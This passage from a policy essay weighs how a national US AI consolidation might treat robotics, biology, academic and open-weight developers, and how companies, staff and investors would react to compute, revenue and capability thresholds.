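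Ten thousand hours of robot data is very little by the standards of language models. If a robot's controller issues 50 commands a second, those hours contain 1.8 billion commands, whereas a large language model may learn from 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because each command goes with several images, but it shows why these firms want a model that can already recognize everyday objects such as cups.

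Carmakers have much more data and hardware. Tesla trains networks for its cars and its Optimus robot on video, and by the end of 2024 it had a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. By contrast, Hyundai's robotics company, Boston Dynamics, agreed in January 2026 to use Google DeepMind's models in its Atlas humanoids.

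Google DeepMind and Nvidia build both robotics models and general-purpose ones. Gemini Robotics is a version of Gemini that also outputs movement. Nvidia has also trained "world models", which predict how a scene will change and can produce video for training robots. It trained the first group, called Cosmos, on 10,000 H100s for three months. At the same assumed speed, that is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as Evo 2.

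### A route to frontier AI or a user of it?

Training compute figures are unusually complete for OpenVLA, an open robotics model that researchers from Stanford and other institutions published in 2024. It is based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens using about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The robot training took 21,500 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which is at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP at the chips' peak speed. More than three-quarters of the combined compute therefore went into a language model that the robotics researchers had downloaded. They were users of general-purpose AI, so taking over their project would have taught a government almost nothing about how to train it.

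The answer is different when the developer trained the underlying model itself. Gemini Robotics comes from a frontier lab, and that lab is still capable of frontier work after adapting Gemini to control robots. It is therefore useful for an official to ask who trained the general-purpose model, and with how much compute.

Some researchers expect robotics to become a separate route to general intelligence. They argue that text gives a model only a limited understanding of the physical world, and that a system that learned to predict the world from video could plan and reason better than a language model. Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found a company on this idea. If he is right, a consolidation limited to language model developers would miss the most important companies. But the systems now doing research mathematics and writing the labs' software were trained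 mainly on text and code, and no robotics model has come close to matching them. Because the case for video-trained models is still a prediction, a government would do better to monitor the large ones than to absorb their developers.

### Absorbing the specialists

With a 10^23 threshold for biology, an American consolidation would take the Arc Institute and Biohub, both nonprofits, but it could not take Basecamp Research, which is in London. It also could not recall copies of models already released. People have downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from one website alone. Eight of the 13 tools in the index's red group are open source, according to Transformer. Zakaria counts 24 countries among the developers of the 57 leading tools. Absorbing these developers would therefore do little to prevent misuse.

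Including biology model builders could do a lot of harm to drug discovery. Drug companies can now download a model, run it on their own secret data and adapt it. A closed government project would have good reasons to stop publishing weights, and its leaders would probably care more about general-purpose AI than about RNA medicines. Including these developers would also conflict with work the government already funds. In October the Energy Department committed more than $500 million over five years to an international program of open biological data for AI, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026).

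In manufacturing, the government would acquire robot factories and possibly a carmaker. Companies that wanted robots would have to buy them from a state monopoly or import them, most likely from China. A government that wants a military lead might accept this, but it can buy robots under ordinary defense contracts without owning the companies. (The Sanders bill covers "advanced robotics" because it is meant to share wealth, which is a better reason for including a profitable robot maker.)

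If the aim is to end a race between frontier labs, most specialists don't qualify. Under the invented harm values used earlier for absorption, a developer should be covered only if its chance of being able to do frontier work is above about 33 percent. A firm that adapts a downloaded model is far below that. The team behind Evo 2 is a closer case. Evo 2 took about two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek V3, a strong general-purpose model of late 2024 that Brixi and colleagues put at 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP. The team evidently could run training at that scale, but it included Nvidia, which would need its own decision anyway.

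### Leaving them private under separate rules

Congress could instead leave specialists alone and regulate specific dangers. For biology, that might mean keeping data on human viruses out of open models, testing red-group tools before release, and requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. These rules should depend on what a tool can do rather than how much compute it uses, since many such tools need only modest compute, as Zakaria notes. Robots mostly need rules about physical safety, which factories and carmakers already have.

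This treatment would let drug discovery and manufacturing carry on if companies could still get chips and general-purpose models. NVIDIA reports that Evo 2 was trained on 2,048 H100s in Amazon's cloud. If the government's project took all of that cloud's capacity, an exemption for biology would be useless, so the law would have to reserve some computing for exempt work. Hyundai would have a similar problem if the government absorbed Google DeepMind and stopped supplying DeepMind's models. The project would have to license models to robot makers, much as Hadshar and Davidson suggest for companies that fine-tune.

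Exempting robotics and biology companies would keep the consolidated organization smaller, with fewer people and buildings to guard. However, an exempt company could use its chips and staff to build something more general.

### Covering only developers that also train general-purpose models

A third rule would ignore robotics and biology models and cover a developer only if it trains a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. It would include OpenAI and Google DeepMind and leave out Figure, Physical Intelligence, the Arc Institute and Biohub. Nvidia would be covered if its largest Nemotron model passed the threshold.

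Tesla's inclusion would depend on the aggregation rule. Tesla is a separate company from SpaceX, which owns xAI, but Elon Musk runs both. If officials decided that he controls both, Tesla would count as part of a frontier lab.

The main drawback of this approach is its effect on the biology and robotics teams inside covered companies. A government that took all of Google DeepMind would also take the AlphaGenome researchers, and Alphabet's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, could lose colleagues it relies on. Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta have together promised $300 million to the open-data program, and a government owner might not pay the share it took over. Officials could reduce the damage by letting such teams move to a separate private company that would be licensed to use the models they need but banned from training general-purpose ones.

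For a consolidation meant to end a race, this third rule works better than either alternative because it selects developers by the ability the government is trying to contain. It does not cover a dangerous tool from a small biology lab, so the separate biology rules are still needed.

### When should an exemption end?

A specialized developer can become a general one without deciding to. For example, a robotics startup might download an open-weight model and train it to load dishwashers. The next year it might add repair manuals and video so that its robots can fix machines, and then code, because the robots have to program factory equipment. Eventually its engineers might find the downloaded model too limited and train their own on text, code and video, using 10^25 FLOP. The startup would have a good commercial reason for each step, but by the end it would be a general-purpose AI lab that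 also works on robots.

An exemption for models that are "primarily" about robots or biology would let developers do too much general training before they lost it. If 30 percent of a 10^25 FLOP run went to text and code, that part alone would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as all of DeepSeek V3's training. A fixed cap on general training would work better than a limit on its share. The law could exempt any amount of training on robot movements, driving video or biological sequences, but allow no more than, say, 10^24 FLOP on general text and code across all the developer's runs.

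The cap would have to fall to about 6 × 10^22 operations after three years to stay equally strict while better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months. That is less than it took to train the smallest Llama 2 model. Robot makers would then depend almost entirely on models trained by others, so the duty to license models to them would matter more.

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be far too high for this purpose. It is more than 1,000 times the compute used for OpenVLA's robot training, and a company could use nine times as much compute as it took to train DeepSeek V3 before reaching it.

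A cap on compute also needs to be paired with a test of ability, because a developer can distill a stronger model with little compute. Officials could check each year whether an exempt model can write software or carry out AI research. They should not end an exemption merely because a model shows some general form of learning. Evo 2, for example, models only DNA, but it can pick up a pattern from examples in its input, and in one comparison it did so better than language models of similar size.

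Large clusters deserve attention whatever their owners say they are training. An exempt carmaker with 50,000 H100s could switch from training on driving video to training on text and pass 10^26 FLOP within two months, so an annual report would come too late. The carmaker should have to declare each large run and its data in advance, and let inspectors compare the declaration with its logs during the run. If the planned run exceeded the cap, the company could cut the general data, license a model instead, or apply to join the project, all before it had built anything the government wanted to take.

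## Should universities, nonprofits and open-weight developers be included?

Some universities and nonprofits train general-purpose language models, so an exemption for robotics and biology wouldn't cover them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, builds the Olmo series of models. A Stanford University research center started a similar project, Marin. Both publish their training data and code as well as their weights.

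Open-weight developers usually share less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People can use a strong model with only its weights, but they learn much less about how to make one.

### What these groups can train

The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Training and evaluating it took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100s, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), which puts the cost at $2.75 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 6.1 trillion training tokens for the series' latest version, which implies about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens). Marin trained a model of the same size on slightly more tokens, using Google's TPUs. One person kept that run going on most days, according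 to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

A Swiss public consortium used public supercomputers to train Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the same as for the model underlying Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

The figures for DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI in the table are estimates by Epoch AI, which labels the last two speculative.

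| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, 129 billion parameters (2026) | Stanford-led project | 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Ai2 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2% |
| Marin, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Stanford-led project | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters (2025) | Swiss public consortium | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
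| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

Ai2 also had computing help that the formula leaves out. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 1.49 million chip-hours for the final Olmo 3 runs and another 4.9 million, on different chips, for writing synthetic training data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Even at peak speed, the Frontier chips would have added less than 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Olmo 3 therefore probably stays under 10^25 FLOP even if a law counts all the compute, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

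University clusters are small. Stanford Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* describes a 2026 training campaign on 192 H100s in the university's own cluster. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips would need about five months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 41 years to reach 10^26. The National AI Research Resource, a federal program that began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on government and company machines, but it divides that time among hundreds of projects and so does little to make one very large run possible.

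The biggest American exception is a five-year, $152 million program, backed by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, in which Ai2 builds open models for science. Its cluster went live in May 2026, according to labindex, a directory of AI labs. One year's funding, about $30 million, would buy 3 × 10^25 FLOP at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Spending all $152 million on compute would buy 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold, but would leave nothing for salaries.

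### Is frontier training out of academic reach?

Ball and Ramakrishnan assume that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from a handful of companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint frontier project run by the United States and its allies, and argues that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the money to train frontier systems. He expects a leading training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

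The 2026 figures support this for the largest runs. Grok 4 took about 400 times as much compute as Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026, and Microsoft then hired him and several colleagues. Explaining the resignation, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." GeekWire also reports that Ai2's main funder is moving from general support to funding individual proposals, and is expected to favor practical uses of AI over building open models.

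The assumption is weaker for models slightly behind the frontier. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took 86 times as much compute. Apertus used slightly more compute than Kimi K2.5 but is far weaker. So a public consortium can already do a final training run of this size, but it lacks the experiments, post-training and experience that made Kimi good.

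University researchers can take their experience to a company. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, judged in 2026 that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded its developer, Z.ai, in 2019. An official who had looked only at Tsinghua's own models would have missed the main result of its research.

Belfield lists developments that would undermine his assumption, including much better algorithms and advances in distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites. Algorithms are already getting much better.

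### Whom each boundary would catch

A revenue test excludes Ai2, but not necessarily a university. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants, investments and hospitals, so under California's law it would probably count as a large frontier developer if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. It doesn't count now because its models are too small. The Sanders bill avoids this problem by counting only receipts from AI businesses.

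Z.ai shows how a revenue test can miss a company that grew out of a university. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the state laws' threshold for a large developer, and its July 2026 market value at $65 billion. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, an American company with the same revenue would pass $500 million in 2028 and become a large developer in 2029.

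A spending test leaves these groups out by a wide margin. The $30 million a year for Ai2's science program is 3 percent of the $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

The lowest compute limit in the treaty proposals, 10^24 FLOP, would stop Ai2, Marin and an American version of Apertus from repeating their largest training runs. A 10^25 limit would stop none of them at first. But if officials halved it every nine months to keep pace with better algorithms, in a little over two years it would fall to the amount of compute used to train Ai2's Olmo 3. The limit would then cover nonprofits even if their training runs had not grown.

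A capability test could cover a very small group. Suppose a professor and four students find a method that lets a $1 million training run match the previous year's best models. Absorbing them would achieve little if they had already posted the method online.

### Containing training runs or containing ideas

A consolidation could try to contain either large training runs, which need chips, electricity and money, or the ideas behind them. Universities play little part in large training runs but contribute many of the ideas. In 2022, for example, a Stanford-led group published FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, and AI companies soon adopted it widely. Universities also train many of the people the labs hire.

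Marin's smallest run in the table shows how little compute a useful idea can take. Before training, the team published a prediction of the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the actual loss was lower than the predicted 2.252. The run would cost about $100,000 at Grok 4's rate, but being able to forecast a model's performance is valuable to anyone planning to spend $500 million on one.

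If the consolidation covered only training, universities such as Stanford could still publish their methods, and foreign labs could still read them. Private American labs could also use these methods, up to the amount of compute the ban allowed.

Including research in the consolidation would close that channel, but the rules would have to cover lectures, theses and papers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute applies to "any activity intended to develop or train" general-purpose models, so only its $1 billion threshold excludes a graduate seminar. They also point out that lawmakers would struggle to describe dangerous algorithms in advance, and that the description might reveal secrets. American courts are far more suspicious of a ban on publishing than of limits on industrial activity.

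American policy mostly leaves academic research open. A 1985 presidential directive says the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification when it needs secrecy. Export controls also generally exempt published research. A consolidation that covered ideas would reverse this policy for a whole academic field.

### Weights that are already public

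Absorbing an open-weight developer stops its next release. As with biology models, consolidation can't recall models that are already public. It also has no effect on developers in China, who make most of the best open-weight models. How much these limits matter depends on how far those models are behind the closed ones.

The most recent estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days from when a closed model reaches a score to when an open-weight model matches it. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

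To measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It then found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter definition, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, it was six months.

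Government testers have reached different estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to five months on 70 narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. On a broader index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

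Open-weight models seem to trail models on public sale by three to eight months. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers couldn't prepare for. Leading labs also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the lag behind the models a government project would hold is probably longer.

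These figures weaken the case for absorbing American open-weight developers. Ergo is 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so taking over Amazon's team would not lower the quality of the best model that anyone can download. But it would make American companies that want to run models themselves more dependent on Chinese ones. A closed project could stop selling access to American models, which might slow Chinese developers if they rely heavily on distilling those models. How heavily they rely on it is disputed.

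According to Mozilla, the US government debated a broader measure, a ban on open weights, in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What researchers and open-source developers would lose

Ai2 argues that independent researchers have used its open releases to find problems that would stay hidden in a closed model, including unintended behavior and gaps in medical knowledge. Others have traced the source of a model's reasoning ability or measured how much text it copied from books. This kind of work often requires more than the final weights. Researchers may also need the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

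Much of this work can use small models. At the end of November, Ai2 released five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a way to use modest computing to study how models learn. Even if the largest had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken only 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether a frontier model deceives its users has to study a model capable of deceiving them.

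Open-source developers would lose models they can adapt without permission. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for East African farmers who have no signal. A government project with military priorities would be unlikely to build either. But both depend on models far below the frontier, which a high compute threshold would exempt.

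Those who favor secrecy reply that publication helps careless and hostile people as much as careful ones. If a university has published an algorithmic method, a foreign adversary doesn't need to steal it from a lab, as Ball and Ramakrishnan fear one might. People can also use open-weight models to do direct harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each.

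This is a strong argument for reviewing particular results before publication, but a much weaker one for absorbing universities, since most of their AI research has no such use. A US advisory board took a narrower approach in biology in December 2011, when it asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board supported publication of revised papers the following March. The process was messy and the delay lasted only months, but it didn't require the government to take control of virology research.

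### Exemptions, access and contracts

Academic and nonprofit groups would need an exemption only if a consolidation bans private training far below 10^26 FLOP, because none of their models comes near that level. An exemption up to 10^25 FLOP would allow every academic and nonprofit project in the table. It would also allow a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is eight months behind the frontier by CAISI's measure. That may be acceptable if the aim is to end a race among the leaders, but not if it is to contain models above a fixed level of hacking ability. A ceiling of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be safer and would still let Ai2 repeat its Olmo 3 training run, but it would rule out a US equivalent of Apertus.

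The ceiling should apply to each model and the runs that led to it, not to a university's total. Twenty unrelated groups that each used 10^23 FLOP would together reach 2 × 10^24, though none of them had come close to training a frontier model.

New York exempts accredited colleges but not Ai2, whose work closely resembles Stanford's. Exempting published, noncommercial research below the ceiling would treat the two institutions alike.

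Like exempt biology developers, these groups would need a reserved share of computing. Marin credits Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free computing, with making the project possible.

The government's project could let outside researchers study models that no university can afford to train, with access to weights and checkpoints in secure rooms. But the project would choose who got in, and it might turn away its critics or stop them from publishing their findings. An independent body could make those decisions instead. Even then, access works better as an addition to open models than as a replacement, because researchers who want to test a different way of training need to train models themselves.

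A contract makes more sense than absorption for a university group with rare skills. The University of California ran Los Alamos under such an arrangement. Dual appointments are already normal in AI. Farhadi and two colleagues, for example, planned to keep their faculty posts at the University of Washington when they joined Microsoft. The government could hire such a group to work at a separate site with its own computers, while the rest of the department taught and published as before.

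The contract could require the group's members to submit papers on related subjects for review. That would give the project some control over ideas, but only over those of people who had agreed to it. Doctoral students should stay on the open side, since they need to publish their theses. The hardest part would be handling professors who both work on secret methods and advise students, because they may not always remember which ideas came from the secret work.

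## How would developers, staff and investors respond to each boundary?

Once a government announces a boundary, companies near it can train smaller models, test less or sell less, and their staff and investors can go elsewhere. No country has set such a boundary for a national AI consolidation, but economists have measured how firms behave near other legal thresholds.

### Firms that stop at the line

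A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) looked for firms that avoid these duties by staying at 49 employees. They used tax returns from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, and focused on manufacturing.

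Normally the number of firms falls by a steady percentage for each 1 percent increase in size. The French data instead have a bulge just below 50 employees, a dip that ends at about 59, and fewer large firms than the pattern among small ones would predict. Garicano and colleagues estimate from these distortions that the duties cost a firm about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47.

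Other economists doubt that the effect is so large. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations*, estimate a one-time cost of about one year of an average employee's salary, plus a payroll tax of 0.04 percent. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees?*, question whether the firms really stayed small. When they counted employees from payroll records instead of tax returns, the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their size rose from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms risked heavy fines for errors in their payroll declarations but no tax penalty for a wrong headcount on a tax return.

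Garicano and colleagues had already considered misreporting in their 2016 paper and doubted that it could explain much of the pattern. France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and payroll data gave similar estimates. The dispute matters for AI because officials have to reconsider the threshold if developers really train smaller models, but need better records if developers only report smaller ones.

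The evidence on American banks is less disputed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave banks extra duties at $10 billion in assets and more at $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, studied about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks with at least $1 billion in assets, from 2001 to 2019. After the act, banks clustered just below both thresholds, which they had not done before. They did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers can't explain the pattern. The clustering shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

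The burden that caused this was small. Alvero and colleagues estimate it at 0.41 percent of annual profits at the first threshold and another 0.11 percent at the second, or about $4.2 million a year for a $50 billion bank.

Their model also gives a formula for how far a firm would shrink to avoid a larger burden. If crossing the threshold costs a share τ of profits, and the largest firm willing to shrink would otherwise be k times the threshold, then τ = 1 − (1 + ln k) / k.

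| Share of profits lost by crossing | Largest firm that would shrink to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.41% | 1.1 times the threshold |
| 10% | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.4 times |
| 90% | 49 times |

Alvero and colleagues built the model for banks facing small costs, so the lower rows are only a rough guide to AI labs facing a takeover. But those rows suggest a much stronger response than anything in the French or American data. A bank that would have had $11 billion in assets shrinks to $10 billion, whereas a lab whose owners expected to lose half its value might cut a planned run from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26.

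### Nvidia's chips for China

AI hardware companies have already designed products around a legal limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The data speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia's A100 reached. According to Fortune (2023), the controls threatened to cost Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

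Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reports that by early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia then made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that both chips had slower connections than the originals but the same peak processing performance. DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

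A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the government would drop the limit on data exchange and add a measure called performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area, to "preempt future workarounds". Officials probably wanted to lower the performance limit from 4,800 to 1,600, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, but a lower limit alone would have covered old data center chips and ordinary gaming chips. They therefore required a regular license for data center chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The new rule still covered some gaming chips and data center chips that nobody needs for training frontier models.

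Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the change as a signal that chip designers shouldn't bother making special versions for China, because "The rules will catch up." AMD's plans for such a chip ended after the change. But Nvidia designed another, the H20, which had a performance score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The new rule required exporters to notify the government about a chip with that density only if it scored at least 2,400, or about a chip with that score only if its density was at least 3.2. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

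The case shows that a capable company can redesign a product within weeks of a new limit, while officials may take a year to respond. In a consolidation, a developer that stayed below the threshold for a year could train several models and publish their weights before officials revised the rule.

### Gaining ability without crossing a compute line

Under a compute test, a developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can use 9.9 × 10^25 instead, and its model will probably lose little ability. The developer can also look for ability that takes less compute, and the best-documented method is distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 47 percent on a mathematics competition, while distillation, which trained it on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1, brought it to 73 percent.

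Soon afterwards, researchers from Stanford and other institutions trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Both experiments started from a strong open-weight model and measured a narrow skill, so they don't show that anyone can copy a whole frontier model for a few dollars. But the training that added the skill used only about a ten-millionth of the American compute threshold.

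Developers of closed models already complain about large-scale distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much their models improved.

After a consolidation, the best teacher model would be the government's own. If the project sold access to it, any company could train a smaller model on its answers. Counting the teacher's compute, as Casper and colleagues recommend, would put such a company far over the line, but it would do the same to a hospital that used a few thousand answers to train a system for sorting patient records.

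Better algorithms raise a similar difficulty. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design and then trains a new model that stays below the threshold. A law could cover the new model because a covered model helped design it. Officials would then have to decide how much the covered model contributed to the discovery, and whether to cover models built on later versions of the design too.

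### Not looking, and not selling

Under a capability test, a developer can benefit from not knowing what its models can do. It might run fewer tests, schedule them late, or avoid hiring people skilled at finding dangerous abilities. These are predictions, since no country takes over labs that fail a test, but French evidence on self-reported firm size makes them plausible. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or with an election under way to create one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when a firm's declared size passed 49 employees. A developer that reports its own test results could similarly influence whether the rule applies to it.

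Labs now have some reasons to test honestly, such as their customers' trust and their own safety. But OpenAI's announcement about Astra's hacking ability only restricted early access to the model's strongest abilities. If OpenAI had stood to lose its independence over the same result, its managers would have had a strong reason to delay the test, and the delay would have left them knowing less about the danger. Every capability test has a timing problem, but this one would be worse because the delay would be deliberate.

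Under an organization test, a developer could split itself into several companies. The French evidence that firms do this is weak. Garicano and colleagues found that firms without any parent or subsidiary also clustered below 50 employees, so splitting can't be the main explanation for the clustering. The clustering was less pronounced when they added subsidiaries together, which may mean that some groups had divided themselves. Splitting a firm also costs money and weakens the owner's control. It would be especially hard for a frontier lab, since a large training run needs the staff and chips to work together.

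Delaying sales would be easier. A lab that had earned $480 million by November could start its next large contract in January and stay below the state laws' $500 million threshold for that year. A lab with patient investors could postpone its first product. A lab's founders could also put a new project in a new company, which would have no revenue or spending from the year before. An aggregation rule would combine the two companies if they had common owners, but not merely because their founders had worked together.

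### Engineers who leave

When a government absorbs a company, it gets the chips, contracts and weights, but employees can still resign. Former staff of the big labs have repeatedly founded new ones and raised money quickly.

| New lab | Founders' previous employers | Founded | An early funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | $124 million |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | 2023 | €105 million |
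| Safe Superintelligence | Mainly OpenAI | 2024 | $1 billion |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | 2024 | $2 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | 2025 | $2 billion |

At Grok 4's training cost per FLOP, $2 billion would pay for 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The founders of these labs chose to leave private employers, so we can't use the table to estimate how many people would leave a government project. Some might welcome public service or better access to chips. Others would object to military work, or lose shares that were a large part of their pay.

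California law makes it hard to keep researchers from competing. The state's Business and Professions Code has long voided most contracts that stop people from practicing a lawful profession. In 2008 the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. A law in force since 2024 extends the rule to agreements that workers signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an ordinary noncompete agreement would be unenforceable against most of their researchers.

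One exception allows a person who sells a business, or all of their shares in one, to agree not to compete with the buyer in the area where the business operates. The government could therefore seek such promises from founders as part of a purchase. Such promises would be much harder to justify for an engineer who owned a tiny fraction of the company, because courts look for a genuine sale of the business's goodwill.

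Congress could override California's ban on noncompetes for employees of the project, though it could not force anyone to keep working there. A paid waiting period would be fairer than an unpaid one. Google DeepMind has reportedly used noncompetes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where the law allows reasonable ones. A year's delay would help the project in a fast-moving field, but departing staff would still know how to train models when it ended. Trade secret law would forbid them to use the project's confidential methods, but they could still use their general skills.

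A ban on private frontier training applies to any new lab, whoever founded it, so it does more than any employment contract to prevent new frontier labs. Former staff could still work below the training threshold, where their knowledge of efficient methods would be most valuable. Each group that leaves would also make the original threshold less suitable.

Some staff would go abroad. The Sanders bill's rules on foreign parent companies don't cover individuals. American chip controls do, restricting what "U.S. persons" may do to support advanced chipmaking in China. A similar rule for AI would not bind the many foreign researchers in American labs, and allied governments would object if it stopped Americans from working in London or Toronto. The United States has more power over computing capacity than over people, because American companies own most of that capacity. TechSpot's *US closes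 the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips they can't legally buy. Washington could apply such limits to a new lab in an allied country, but that would mean treating allies' companies as suspects.

### Money for companies near the line

Investors buy shares in an AI startup because it might become very valuable. If success leads to a takeover, the value of those shares depends on what the government would pay. Suppose a startup has a 10 percent chance of being worth $20 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. Ignoring risk and delay, it is worth $2 billion today. If the government would absorb it on success and pay half its value, it is worth $1 billion today, and a funding round at a $1.5 billion valuation no longer makes sense.

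The rule could also lower the value of companies it was never meant to reach. If a robotics company has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly included and absorbed at half its value, its expected value falls by 5 percent. Investors who can't judge that chance may demand a larger discount or wait to invest until officials publish their first decisions.

The bank study gives some support for this prediction. In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the Dodd-Frank thresholds reduced the number of new banks with less than $10 billion in assets, although neither threshold applied to them yet. Founders of a small bank expect to profit from its growth, so a cost that comes with growth makes the bank less attractive to start. Larger banks gained market share in the simulation. But the estimated costs explained only a small part of the fall in bank values after the 2008 financial crisis, so a drop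 in AI investment after a new law might also have other causes.

Firms safely outside a boundary may gain. In the French study, small firms were the main winners, because larger firms hired fewer people and wages fell. A biology company with a secure exemption might find it easier to recruit engineers who don't want to work for the government, and investors might move money to it from general-purpose labs.

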